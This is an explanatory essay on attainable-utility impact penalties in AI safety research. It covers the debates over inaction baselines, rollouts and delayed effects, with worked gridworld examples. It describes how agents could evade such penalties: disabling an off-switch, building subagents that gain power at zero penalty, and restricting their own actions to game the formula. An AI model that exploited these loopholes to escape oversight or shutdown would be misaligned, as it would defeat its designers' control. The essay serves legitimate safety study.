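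Turner replied with the example of a factory manager who must make a lot of paperclips this month but will be fired for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah answered that the example is clear only because the order names the forbidden acts. He asked whether the order would allow the manager to repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a steel that causes fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions but did not answer them in that exchange, though he said he still had an intuition that the idea had some merit.

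Another reader objected to how the penalty is scaled. The penalty shrinks when the best available action is far better than doing nothing, so an agent could arrange a moment when an enormous reward is within reach and try to gain power then, incurring a smaller penalty. Turner replied that designers could limit rewards to between 0 and 1, and that experiments could uncover some of these odd incentives.

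### Damage that brings the agent no power

An own-goal penalty also abandons AUP's original purpose of preventing side effects. If the factory robot wrecks the expensive machine, it can still deliver boxes just as well, so the penalty is zero. Wrecking a machine the robot needed for its deliveries would also go unpenalised, because the formula ignores decreases in the robot's ability to achieve its goal. Krakovna concluded that this version cannot prevent side effects even in principle, whereas random auxiliary goals can. She also thought it odd to base the penalty on the primary reward, since designers use an impact measure because that reward is a poor guide to what people want.

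Turner accepted that the formula would do badly in ordinary side-effect tests, but he was working on a different case, in which a superintelligent agent has to do something modest without taking over the world. Such an agent would realize that breaking vases gets it into trouble, and would avoid breaking them as long as people had power over it. He therefore thought the problem of power-seeking had to come first. In a small game, by contrast, people can affect the world only through the agent, so preserving the agent's abilities preserves theirs. He said that where to draw the line between these cases was a great question.

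This defence depends on the convergence conjecture, which Krakovna did not find convincing. She described an AI system rewarded for designing new viruses in a laboratory. If a virus escaped by accident, it could kill most life on Earth without making the system any better at designing viruses. The system would therefore be penalised for reading a biology textbook, which would improve its ability to design viruses, but not for causing the pandemic.

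Krakovna also complained that the proposal had undergone no real experimental test, and that a careless reader of the series might think the results for random goals applied to it. Turner answered that the formula had been validated, though not thoroughly, and that he had clearly distinguished the versions. Krakovna's complaint about testing seems justified, since the off-switch world was the only test and the threshold there may reflect little more than the length of the route.

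At the end of the series, Turner gave a 65% probability that, for superhuman systems, penalising an agent for gains at its own goal is better than penalising it for gains at other goals. He later changed his mind and told a reader that penalising gains in average attainable utility gives more sensible incentives. He still thought there might be a good way to penalise an agent for getting better at its own goal, but said this formula did not provide one.

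### If the reward is not the agent's goal

By September 2021, Turner had more general doubts. He said on the AXRP podcast that limiting impact doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system has the goal its designers specified. He also thought that maximizing an objective was the wrong way to describe the kind of agent people should want.

He set out the first of these doubts in full in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), the essay behind the warning he later attached to his work on AUP. Suppose someone trains an agent by rewarding it whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the processes that led to that action, such as recognizing rubbish and grasping it. Thoughts about reward did not lead to the action, so training has not strengthened them. If the agent later learns that a certain button produces reward, it has no particular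 reason to press it. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes but did not make them care about genetic fitness as such.

The argument undermines an assumption behind the own-goal penalty. Turner had reasoned that the agent's ability to earn the primary reward is the same thing as its ability to achieve its own goal, so one can't change without the other. But suppose that training on a paperclip reward produces a system that really cares about keeping its machines running. It could build a device that caps its paperclip production at the old level, then acquire all the power it wanted for the sake of the machines, and the penalty would stay at zero. This is the loophole that the proposal was meant to close, except that the primary reward has taken the place of the auxiliary goal. Random goals are less exposed to this problem, since nobody assumed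 that the agent cared about them.

The penalty could still be useful as a training signal, because it would discourage the kinds of action that incurred it during training. But calculating which plan maximizes R′ would no longer predict what the trained system does. *Reward is not the optimization target* advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize and to ask what sort of thinking a reward builds up in the agent.

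The essay is about one family of training methods, in which rewards adjust the agent's behaviour directly and the agent doesn't plan with a model of the world. Its argument applies less to a program that calculates R′ for each possible plan and carries out the best one, as the planners in the gridworlds did with their own penalties. For such a program, R′ is the goal, and the objections of Krakovna and Shah apply in full. Turner now thinks a trained system might seek reward for its own sake more readily than he believed in 2022, because language models have already learned what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. He still doesn't expect this to happen unless someone trains for it.

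## A dropped vase, an off-switch and a red light: effects that arrive later

The own-goal penalty used a different goal, but like the original AUP formula, it still compared each action with doing nothing for one step. One step is long enough to show the damage when a robot walks into a vase, but too short to show damage that takes several steps to occur.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the Correction world, where the agent shuts down unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is running, and γ is 0.996.

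| What happens at the first step | Attainable utility for staying on |
|---|---|
| The agent disables the switch | 1/(1 − γ) = 250 |
| The agent does nothing for one step | γ/(1 − γ) = 249 |
| The agent shuts down for good | 0 |

Waiting is worth almost as much as disabling the switch, because after one step the agent still has time to disable it. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. (The figure of 249 leaves out the reward for the step spent waiting. The agent is still running on that step, so if its reward counts, both values are 250 and the penalty is zero.)

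Dividing by the scale of 249 and multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives penalties of about 0.003 for the one-step comparison and 0.67 for the comparison with shutdown. Finishing the level is worth a net 0.33, which is more than the first penalty but less than the second. The experiments used random goals instead, but a shut-down agent can't earn reward for those either, and the results fit this arithmetic. The model-free agent, which looked one step ahead, disabled the switch, while the AUP planner left it alone.

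The same thing happens whenever the best plan for an auxiliary goal would include the action one step later anyway, as with the machine that was still for sale the next day.

### Inaction rollouts

The planners looked ahead by means of inaction rollouts. The standard illustration is a vase dropped from a high building. Suppose a drone is holding the vase, and would get home sooner without the weight. If it lets go, the vase breaks four steps later. The drone could still dive and catch the vase after one or two steps, but not after three. To find the penalty for letting go, the agent does the following:

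1. It predicts the state after letting go, and the state after doing nothing for one step, which here means holding on.
2. It continues both predictions as if it did nothing from then on.
3. It works out its attainable utilities along both branches and compares them.

Suppose one auxiliary goal gives 0.1 points for each step on which the vase is intact. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a vase that stays intact forever is worth 1 point.

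| Steps after the choice | Vase, if the drone lets go | Value of the vase goal | Value if the drone holds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falling, can still catch it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Falling, can still catch it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Falling, out of reach | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Broken | 0 | 1.00 |

A comparison after one step finds no difference, and a comparison after four steps finds a difference of 1.

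Krakovna and colleagues (2020) explain that rollouts are needed because a broken vase is already the default outcome by the time the vase reaches the ground. With attainable utility, it also matters whether the drone could have caught the vase. If nothing could stop the fall, the vase goal would be worth only 0.27 after the first step, and the one-step comparison would penalize the drop immediately. It misses harm that the agent could still prevent but does not intend to.

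Turner and colleagues compared the two branches at a single late moment, time step 9. This is simple to compute but takes no account of anything that happens afterwards. In the relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues use a weighted average over all later steps instead:

rollout value of s = (1 − γ) × [V(s) + γ × V(s after one no-op) + γ² × V(s after two no-ops) + …]

For the vase goal, the rollout value is 1.00 if the drone holds on and about 0.20 if it lets go, so the change is 0.80.

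Either method needs a model that predicts what happens when the agent does nothing. In the gridworlds, the researchers supplied a perfect one. A learned model would make mistakes, and they add up over a long rollout. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets nine steps in a row right about 91% of the time and a hundred in a row right about 37% of the time. Chance events are also a problem, because the shortcut that Krakovna and colleagues used to compute the average works only in a deterministic world. Their version of the off-switch world wasn't deterministic, so they had no results there for the stepwise baseline.

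Lindner and colleagues object to freezing the agent after its first action. If a robot jumps, it can't control its landing in the rollout, so a safe jump may count as a fall. They suggest continuing the rollout with some other policy, such as the agent's current one. But that policy depends on the penalty, which would then depend on the policy, so the designers would have to work out both together. There is also a case for freezing the agent, since people may need to switch the robot off at any moment, and a plan that ends badly if interrupted is more dangerous than one that doesn't.

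### The open door and the red light

As with the running tap, a rollout penalizes the agent for setting a delayed effect in motion but gives it no reason to stop the effect afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues show this in the 2020 paper with an agent that has to go to the shop. The agent opens the front door to leave, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can save the vase by closing the door.

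With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the whole penalty for the vase when it opens the door, because in the rollout it then stands still and the wind blows in and breaks the vase. It receives this penalty whether or not it closes the door later. Once the agent is outside, a broken vase is the default outcome, so if the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the agent receives another penalty for closing the door and saving the vase.

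The inaction baseline compares the house with one where the agent never opened the door. The vase is intact in that comparison house, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

The second example, in Vika's post, is an agent that has to drive a car from A to B along a straight road. The agent must accelerate to set off, after which the car keeps its speed unless the agent acts. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. If the agent does nothing, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian. To avoid this, the agent has to brake, wait, and accelerate again.

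Suppose that a collision changes the agent's auxiliary abilities by 1 and that nothing else on the road affects them. The table shows the penalty at each step before multiplying by λ. The stepwise column includes rollouts, and both columns count gains and losses.

| What the agent does | State it reaches | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs the light** | | | |
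| Accelerates at A | Moving towards the red light | 1 | 0 |
| Does nothing | Past the light, pedestrian hit | 0 | 1 |
| Does nothing | At B, pedestrian hit | 0 | 1 |
| *Total* | | *1* | *2* |
| **Stops at the light** | | | |
| Accelerates at A | Moving towards the red light | 1 | 0 |
| Brakes | Standing at the light, pedestrian safe | 1 | 0 |
| Accelerates again | On the way to B, pedestrian safe | 0 | 0 |
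| *Total* | | *2* | *0* |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted collision as soon as it sets off. When it reaches the light, the collision is the default outcome, and the agent would be penalized again for preventing it.

No choice of λ corrects this. If reaching B earns 1 point and we ignore discounting, running the light is worth 1 − λ, stopping is worth 1 − 2λ, and staying at A is worth 0. The agent runs the light if λ is below 1 and never sets off if λ is above 1. Counting only losses would remove the penalty for braking, but the two drives would then incur the same penalty, and the agent would prefer to run the light because it is quicker. With the inaction baseline, stopping is worth 1 and running the light is worth 1 − 2λ, so the agent brakes unless λ is so small that the time saved is worth more than the penalty.

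Krakovna and colleagues did not test this in their gridworlds, none of which contained a delayed effect of this kind. The argument doesn't depend on an experiment, though, because the stepwise baseline never penalizes doing nothing, however the designers measure deviation.

In the comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed the penalty based on twenty billion questions, thought the example showed instead that an impact measure has to account for what things mean to people, since killing a pedestrian is bad but making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna answered that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, including the pigeon's flight. The deviation measure should then give more weight to the pedestrian, and she expected attainable utility to do so because hitting the pedestrian removes more options. As in the Damage world, however, those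 options are the agent's own.

### Delayed effects against offsetting

Braking at the light and closing the door are both forms of offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to offset, so the agent leaves the rescued vase off the conveyor belt but also leaves the front door open. Under the inaction baseline, the agent closes the door but puts the vase back on the belt.

Vika's post describes this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. The starting-state baseline avoids the trade-off, since the door was closed and the vase intact at the beginning. But it would again give the agent a reason to take the sushi away from the customer.

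The post's preferred solution is to use the inaction baseline and reward the agent for every step on which the task remains done. This works only if the reward is larger than the penalty. In the vase world, the discounted unreachability measure penalized the agent by about 0.06λ per step for keeping the rescued vase safe, so a reward of 1 per step is enough only if λ is below about 17. With a higher λ, the agent would still put the vase back.

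One of Lindner and colleagues' objections is that the agent would have an incentive to avoid shutdown, and in this example the incentive could be strong. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, 1 point per step is worth 100 points in total. The agent would lose those 100 points if someone switched it off after the rescue, whereas it would lose nothing if it had received a single reward for the rescue.

The post's compromise is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. This works for both the rescued vase and the red light. The agent earns no reward before it reaches B, so at the light its actions are still compared with staying parked at A, and it brakes.

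But if the designers add a small reward for passing a checkpoint between A and the light, the baseline restarts while the car is moving, and the collision becomes the default again. Vika's post recommends an inaction rollout at every restart and at the end of the episode, to catch effects that have not yet happened. The rollout at the checkpoint would penalize the agent once for the predicted collision, whether or not it later braked. The red-light problem would therefore return after every reward.

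The inaction baseline has a practical drawback. Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The stepwise baseline meets this condition, but the inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed since the start. A third proposal is to predict what would happen if the agent never acted, pick one state from that sequence at random, and use it as the comparison throughout.

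This makes the penalty easier to learn from, but it can bring interference back. In the made-up sushi example, suppose the random state comes from before the meal with probability p. The average penalty under the starting-state and inaction baselines is then 0.9p for the meal and 0.1 + 0.4p for the dish on the floor. The agent has a reason to knock the dish off whenever p is above 0.2.

The post also suggests calculating a single penalty at the start. The agent would pick a random number of steps, predict where its whole policy would lead after that many steps, and compare the result with doing nothing for the same time. A plan to stop at the light would then incur a smaller penalty than a plan to run it. This requires a complete model of the world, whereas an ordinary inaction rollout only requires predictions for the no-op. The agent must also keep to its plan, because no penalty applies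 after the start.

None of these proposals gives the agent a way to identify which effects are the purpose of its task. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events bring about which others. The vase's survival is a consequence of reaching the goal, so the agent should not undo it. The open door comes before the goal and is not a consequence of it, so the agent may close the door. They consider it an open problem to extend this approach to tasks without a distinct goal state. Even where there is a goal state, some of its consequences may be harmful. If the rescued vase ends up blocking a fire exit, an agent following this rule would leave it there.

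### How far ahead the comparison reaches

A rollout that compares two branches at step 9 does not account for what happens at step 10. Turner and colleagues found that the rollout's length made no difference to their results as long as it included the relevant event, but they had designed the Correction environment and knew that shutdown would come after two steps. If the drone's vase took twelve steps to fall and the drone could still catch it at step 9, the same rollout would not penalize the drop.

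An average over all future steps has no cut-off, but discounting has a similar effect. A change in ability that begins d steps from now and lasts forever has a weight of γᵈ in the average.

| Discount factor γ | Begins after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | Practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

At γ = 0.996, designers would have to make λ about 55 times as large to penalize a loss 1,000 steps away as heavily as they now penalize an immediate one. That would also multiply the penalty for every immediate effect by about 55. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes adjusting λ while the agent is running, but if a harm takes 1,000 steps to appear, the adjustment can't respond to it any sooner.

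*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that no way of combining consequences over time is neutral. Finite horizons leave out late consequences, and discounting gives them less weight. Maximizing average reward per step gives early and late rewards equal weight, but a single finite harm can then disappear in the long-run average. This would particularly affect the stepwise baseline, which penalizes each effect only once. A penalty of 6 points, spread over a million steps, lowers the average by 0.000006. The inaction baseline would fare better, because its penalty continues for as long as the effect does.

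An objective can also be designed so that delay doesn't weaken an agent's avoidance of harm. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a robot that acts to preserve people's power and scores its actions on a logarithmic scale. The difference between two scores determines how much more likely the robot is to choose one action than the other. If the consequences of both actions are equally delayed, both scores fall by the same amount, so the robot avoids taking power away from people in the far future as strongly as it would today. However, this robot has no separate task, whereas an AUP agent weighs its penalty against a primary reward, which may arrive long before the harm.

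Looking further ahead does not always improve an impact measure, because small differences grow over time. In an example from Naiff and Goel, lifting a finger slightly changes the weather, the change in weather delays a conception by a few seconds, and a different person is born. If an impact measure counted such effects, almost any action would have an enormous long-run impact. They argue that the measure should count only impact that the agent can predict to some extent.

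Lindner and colleagues expect this problem to become worse as agents get better at prediction. In a chaotic world, every action would then incur a large penalty, and a λ low enough to let the agent move might be too low to prevent real damage. Attainable utility filters out some of this noise, such as a different pattern of clouds, which changes few abilities, but it would still penalize a hurricane, which changes many. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures. If a hurricane is equally likely whether or not the robot crosses the room, crossing incurs no penalty for the hurricane, even if only one of the two predicted futures contains one. As of 2021, they knew of no impact measure that worked this way.

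## A robot that builds a second robot

An agent more capable than the drone with the vase could build something that makes its own decisions, such as another robot. AI safety researchers call this a subagent. An attainable-utility penalty counts only what the original agent could do, so a subagent can become powerful while the penalty stays at zero. Stuart Armstrong showed this in a series of posts in early 2020, which he later combined into one, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. He worked out the examples on paper, so they show which plan would score best, but not whether a trained agent would find it.

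### Teleporters along a corridor

In Armstrong's first example, a robot earns 1 point if the blue button at the far end of a very long corridor is pressed. It can walk one square at a time, handle objects in the neighbouring squares, or do nothing. Alcoves along one wall contain teleporters. A robot that steps into one can jump to any square from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

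To keep the robot away from the teleporters, the designers give it a single auxiliary goal, a prize for standing on a red button that nobody can reach on foot. The quickest way to win the prize is to walk to the nearest teleporter and jump. If the teleporter is k steps away and the prize is worth Ω, the robot's attainable utility for this goal is

Ω × γᵏ⁺¹

Suppose that the prize is 100, γ is 0.9 and the nearest teleporter is two steps away.

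| What the robot does | Steps to the teleporter afterwards | Attainable utility for the prize | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps towards the teleporter | 1 | 81.00 | 8.10 |
| Stands still | 2 | 72.90 | 0 |
| Steps away from it | 3 | 65.61 | 7.29 |

(Armstrong doesn't divide the penalty by a scale, and λ is 1 here.)

The penalty for either step far exceeds the 1 point for the blue button, so the robot stays exactly two steps from a teleporter all the way down the corridor. Its path zigzags because the alcoves are alternately one and two squares deep. The robot arrives later than it could have but never gains the power to teleport, so the penalty works as intended. The even spacing of the alcoves helps, because if the only teleporters were at the two ends of the corridor, each step away from the nearest one would lower the robot's ability, and it would never set off.

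Now suppose the parts for a second robot are within reach, and the original robot assembles them in the square beside it. While it works, it remains two steps from a teleporter, and walking there is still its quickest way to the prize. Its attainable utility doesn't change, so the penalty is zero. Once the second robot is running, the original robot does nothing for the rest of the episode, which never incurs a penalty under the stepwise inaction baseline. The second robot walks into the teleporter, jumps to the blue button and presses it. The original robot gets the point because the primary reward doesn't depend on which robot presses the button.

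If assembly takes 6 turns, the subagent presses the button after 9, since it needs two steps and a jump. The zigzag walk takes 40 turns. A point after 9 turns is worth 0.39 now, whereas a point after 40 turns is worth 0.015. Building the subagent is the better plan whenever assembly takes at least four turns fewer than the walk. The designers end up with a machine that can go anywhere, which they added the penalty to prevent.

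### Whose ability the formula counts

The flaw is in the definition of attainable utility, which covers only what the robot itself could achieve. The formula treats everything else, including the subagent, as part of the surroundings. But the robot built the subagent and decided how it would respond if the robot ever went after the prize. The robot can therefore influence its own measured ability without reducing what the two machines can do together. Better predictions would not help, because the robot in the corridor already predicts everything correctly.

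An obvious fix is to add the subagent's abilities to the penalty. Armstrong objects that the designers would first have to define a subagent. It need not be intelligent or have anything like a choice of policies. It could be a boulder that the robot has set rolling towards the blue button. Asking how well the boulder could pursue the red button makes no sense, because its momentum determines where it goes. But a subagent's program determines where it goes in much the same way, so it is hard to explain why the subagent "could" have turned aside and the boulder could not.

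Naiff and Goel call attainable utility and reachability "indexical", a term that comes from this debate. The twenty billion questions are not indexical, because a change in the air pressure in Dhaka is the same change no matter which machine caused it.

As a different fix, one reader of Armstrong's post considered removing the comparison with inaction and penalizing high attainable utility directly. The agent would then have an incentive to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goal, because a capable helper, human or machine, raises the agent's own ability to achieve it. The reader compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, which depends on his age and many other factors. Another reader, who thought simple measures could still work, called responsibility a "red herring".

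### What survives under each baseline

Under the stepwise baseline, a subagent defeats every kind of impact measure, including the twenty billion questions. The original robot only has to do nothing after the subagent starts, and the penalty is then zero, whatever the subagent does to the world. (If the world is partly random, two runs of doing nothing can differ, but that difference is noise.)

The inaction baseline is harder to get around because the comparison state stays fixed. Armstrong examined it in a second world, which has a blue button for the task and a red button for the auxiliary goal. This time each button gives 1 point the first time any robot steps on it. The robot starts 8 turns away from the red button, so with γ = 0.9 its attainable utility for pressing that button is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Nothing moves unless the robot acts, so the baseline stays at 0.43.

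The first case is a penalty that counts only gains in ability. The direct route to the blue button passes close to the red one, and the robot would be penalized once it was fewer than 8 turns from the red button. It therefore takes a winding corridor, which needs 28 turns. A subagent can take the direct route and arrive in 9, so building one is worthwhile if construction takes fewer than 19 turns.

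When the subagent is one square from the red button, it could press the button on the next turn, so its attainable utility is 0.9. The original robot is still 8 turns away, so its attainable utility stays at 0.43. It stays there only because the robot has given up control of the subagent. If the robot could order the subagent to turn aside and the subagent would obey, the robot's attainable utility would rise to 0.9, and the penalty would be 0.47.

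The subagent isn't entirely free, however. Suppose the red button lies across the direct route, so that the subagent must step on it. The original robot's best plan for the auxiliary goal is then to wait. Its attainable utility rises towards 1 as the subagent approaches the button, and the robot incurs penalties throughout the approach, so the subagent has to take the long corridor instead.

A slight change to the goal makes the remaining restriction clearer. Suppose the red button gives a reward only if a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. A lone robot still can't cross without a large penalty, because it could easily collect the reward while crossing. But a subagent programmed to stay for exactly two turns can cross without this penalty, because nobody collects the reward. The penalty was meant to stop the robot from gaining the ability to trigger the reward, but with a subagent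 it only stops the reward from being triggered.

The reason is an ordering that holds for any auxiliary goal:

reward actually collected ≤ what the original robot could collect ≤ what both robots could collect together

The first inequality holds because the robot's best policy for a goal does at least as well as the policy it follows. The second holds because two machines that cooperate fully can do at least as well as one machine whose partner has a fixed program. The penalty acts on the middle quantity. If the penalty keeps that quantity from rising, it also limits the reward collected, but it puts no upper limit on the two robots' joint ability. Keeping the middle quantity from falling also keeps the joint ability from falling below that level.

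A penalty on losses therefore still works when the robot can build a subagent. In Armstrong's example, the robot starts 15 turns from the red button, and the subagent needs legs. If the robot gives up its own legs, it can never reach the button, so its attainable utility drops from 0.21 to 0 and it incurs the full penalty. It can avoid the penalty by building a subagent that obeys its orders, but then it has kept the ability that the penalty was meant to preserve.

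AUP counts both gains and losses, so the robot and its subagent have to satisfy the restrictions on both at once. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash in one's pocket by spending it, while carrying a bank card that can always provide more.

| What the measure penalizes | Does a subagent defeat it under the stepwise baseline? | Under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in facts about the world | Yes | No |
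| Losses of this agent's abilities | Yes | No |
| Gains in this agent's abilities | Yes | Mostly: "do not gain this ability" becomes "do not use it" |

These results are a bigger problem for AUP than for relative reachability. In *Subagents and impact measures*, a shorter post of summary tables, Armstrong explains that relative reachability is meant to keep many states reachable for the agent, and a subagent doesn't interfere with that. AUP is also meant to limit the agent's power, and that limit mostly fails. One reader replied that the two measures formally have the same problem, and that it matters less for relative reachability only because that measure is meant to keep the agent's power high. Armstrong agrees that the outcome depends on whether the measure counts gains or losses. A version of AUP that penalized only decreases would withstand subagents as well as relative reachability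 does, but it would not penalize an agent for hiding from shutdown or stealing a machine.

The protection offered by "do not use it" depends on the auxiliary goals. In the corridor, the rule would forbid the subagent from putting anyone on the red button but would allow it to teleport. With a large and varied set of goals, an agent could hardly do anything dramatic without collecting reward for some of them. Armstrong thought a set rich enough for this would resemble the twenty billion questions and would probably prevent the agent from acting at all. A reader disagreed, pointing out that even a set containing every linear function of a camera's pixels is nothing like billions of hand-picked variables.

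### An agent that ties its own hands

The problem can arise without a second robot. Armstrong argues more generally that a penalty based on what an agent could do in future gives the agent a reason to restrict its own future actions. In the world with two buttons, suppose the robot can make itself unable to turn while walking. It can then go straight past the red button without becoming more able to press it, because it can no longer step aside. The restriction doesn't hinder the robot, since it never intended to press that button.

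This kind of agent is time-inconsistent, meaning its current preferences differ from its later ones. An agent with a fixed goal normally has no reason to take options away from its future self, because that self will want the same things and can ignore any option it doesn't need.

Armstrong showed the inconsistency in another gridworld, using the stepwise baseline. The robot starts 7 steps from a red button that defines the auxiliary goal. It can reach the blue button in 8 steps by a direct route that passes within 3 steps of the red button, or in 46 steps by a long route that goes as far as 30 steps away from it. Every step that changes the robot's distance from the red button incurs a penalty. The penalties total 2(γ³ − γ⁷) times the prize for the red button on the direct route, and 2(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) times the prize on the long route.

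The robot can also block itself from moving south for a while without losing any time. The red button lies to the south, so if the block lasts n turns, the robot needs n + 3 turns to reach it from anywhere nearby. Blocking itself incurs a single penalty of (γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³) times the prize. The robot can then walk directly to the blue button without further penalty, because its position no longer affects how soon it could press the red one.

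Suppose that γ is 0.8, the blue button pays 2, the red button would pay 1, and the block lasts 40 turns.

| Plan | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.27 |
| Long route | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Block southward moves, then direct route | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The robot completes the task if the block is in place, but otherwise does best to stay where it is. It would therefore give someone as much as 0.13 points to prevent a move that it was never going to make. Armstrong says time inconsistency is a defect because others can extract reward from such an agent without giving it anything useful in return.

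People restrict themselves too, for example by leaving a credit card at home, but they do it because they expect to be tempted. The robot has no such temptation, and the actions it removes matter only because the penalty formula depends on what would happen if it took them.

The robot's choice depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, passing close to the red button changes the robot's ability to reach it so little that the direct route incurs a penalty of only 0.08, while a 40-turn block would incur 0.28. The robot would then take the direct route and keep its options intact. Changing the baseline, however, does not remove the incentive. With the starting-state or inaction baseline, the robot would have an incentive to make itself unable to reach the red button in fewer than 7 turns, because its ability would then match the baseline exactly, however close it came to the button.

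Armstrong traced the inconsistency to the step in the formula that takes the best of all the agent's possible policies. A penalty that depends only on the state of the world and a comparison state is an ordinary reward function, which gives the agent no reason to limit itself. One reader objected that AUP's reward also depends only on the state and the action, so an AUP agent should be consistent. The objection doesn't apply to the example because the block is not part of the state. If the designers include it in the state, the agent becomes technically consistent but behaves the same way, still trying to reach states where it can't move south.

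Another reader suggested having a separate system calculate the penalty as if the agent still had all its original actions. This would work against a robot that only commits to not turning. It would work less well against a robot that removes its own legs or bricks up a doorway, because the calculation would have to count abilities the robot really has lost. To deal with a subagent, the separate system would have to ignore the subagent's program and consider what else the subagent might do, which brings back the problem of the boulder.

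Self-restriction is not always bad. One commenter observed that an agent might avoid the penalty by gaining only narrow, specialized power instead of general power, and that designers would often prefer this.

### Do rollouts repair it?

Inaction rollouts are the most direct reply to the corridor example. When the subagent is about to start, a rollout predicts what follows if the original robot does nothing, including everything the subagent will do. According to one reader, this is hidden in the corridor only because the original robot alone is rewarded for the red button and the subagent never goes there anyway. If any robot could earn the reward and the subagent pressed the button, the rollout would include that, and the agent would incur a penalty for building the subagent. The designers could also choose auxiliary goals that any subagent would be likely to achieve, such as the reader's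 example of a reward for being in any state other than the one just before the subagent existed.

Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, answered that such a goal requires the designers to identify what a subagent is, which he suspects is impossible. The reader replied that the designers only need to recognize the starting state. That seems right for a world in which nothing else moves. But in a world with weather and people, every later state differs from the starting state, so the agent would earn this reward whether or not it built a subagent.

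Armstrong's second answer is stronger. To deter the robot from building a subagent, the penalty for doing so has to be larger than the penalty for other ways of doing the task, and the designers will have set λ low enough for the robot to do something. An intelligent subagent can adjust its effects on the auxiliary goals more finely than the original robot could with its own few actions, so building it may be the least-penalized way to do anything useful. The reader agreed that this was the relevant comparison.

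Rollouts help because they turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent does. The subagent is no longer completely unconstrained, and the weaker rule "do not use it" applies. But rollouts can also give the agent a reason to build a subagent. On the winding road, an AUP agent incurs a new penalty at every bend for not crashing. If it hands the driving to a second program and then does nothing, those penalties stop.

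The rollout must also continue with the same action that defines the baseline. If the designers kept the no-op as the baseline action but continued the rollout with some other policy, as Lindner and colleagues proposed, the imagined future would differ from the real one, in which the original robot stands idle. A subagent could tell the two apart and behave harmlessly only in the imagined one. Armstrong originally applied this argument to inaction rollouts too, but corrected it after a reader found the flaw. If the rollout assumes inaction and the robot is inactive, the two futures are identical, so a subagent that behaves well in one must behave well in the other.

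### The price of building the subagent

A second reply is that the robot might incur a penalty while building the subagent, even if it incurs none afterwards. Armstrong's *In theory* separates the effect of having a subagent from the effect of making one. To isolate the effect of having one, Armstrong assumes that the robot can build it in a single action. The subagent takes itself apart if the robot switches to pursuing an auxiliary goal on the next turn, and otherwise follows its own program from then on. The formula for attainable utility assumes that the robot switches at once, so the result for each goal is the same as without the subagent, and having one incurs no penalty.

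Armstrong says the construction process is the part of his argument most open to criticism. A half-built machine that the robot could still program for any purpose would raise the robot's attainable utility for many goals. He replies that the robot can settle the subagent's behaviour before it builds the body, so that no general-purpose tool ever exists. This works in the toy worlds. For realistic worlds, he argues only that nobody has proved it impossible and that a very intelligent agent would probably find a way. In his tables, he therefore answers "probably" to whether an agent under AUP can build a subagent, and "yes" for the other two measures.

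Another reader raised a difficulty that the toy worlds leave out. If an agent can build subagents, its attainable utility for a goal may depend mostly on how quickly it could build one for that goal. A robot that uses its only parts to build a powerful machine for some other purpose can no longer build such a subagent, so its attainable utility could fall for every auxiliary goal at once. The penalty might be large enough to rule out the project. Armstrong replied that the subagent, once powerful, can make up for such losses by helping the original robot just enough. The examples don't include enough detail to tell whether it could promise this convincingly at the start, when the penalty applies.

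Turner's own-goal penalty removes one motive for building a subagent, which is to hide a gain in power behind an unchanged auxiliary ability. Turner asked why an agent under this penalty would build one at all. Armstrong answered with an example in which the subagent is part of the best plan for the primary goal. If the agent finishes the subagent on schedule, the subagent is programmed to hold the agent back for one turn before starting work. If the agent pauses for a turn and finishes late, the subagent starts work immediately. The work begins at the same time in both cases, so continuing to build looks no better than pausing, and the penalty is zero.

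Turner broadly agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis that the penalty fails if an agent can restrict its own future actions. He hoped that a better way of measuring inaction would solve the problem, because researchers had declared AUP doomed before and each time a design change had been enough to fix it. But he acknowledged that none of his other improvements had solved this problem, which was some evidence that it was harder.

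### Separate rules for subagents

None of these replies offers a way to measure what an agent and its creations could do together without first defining what counts as a creation. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) uses penalty terms to keep an agent from losing abilities such as making electric cars, and it describes defining and proving safety properties for subagents as a mathematical problem that is still largely open.

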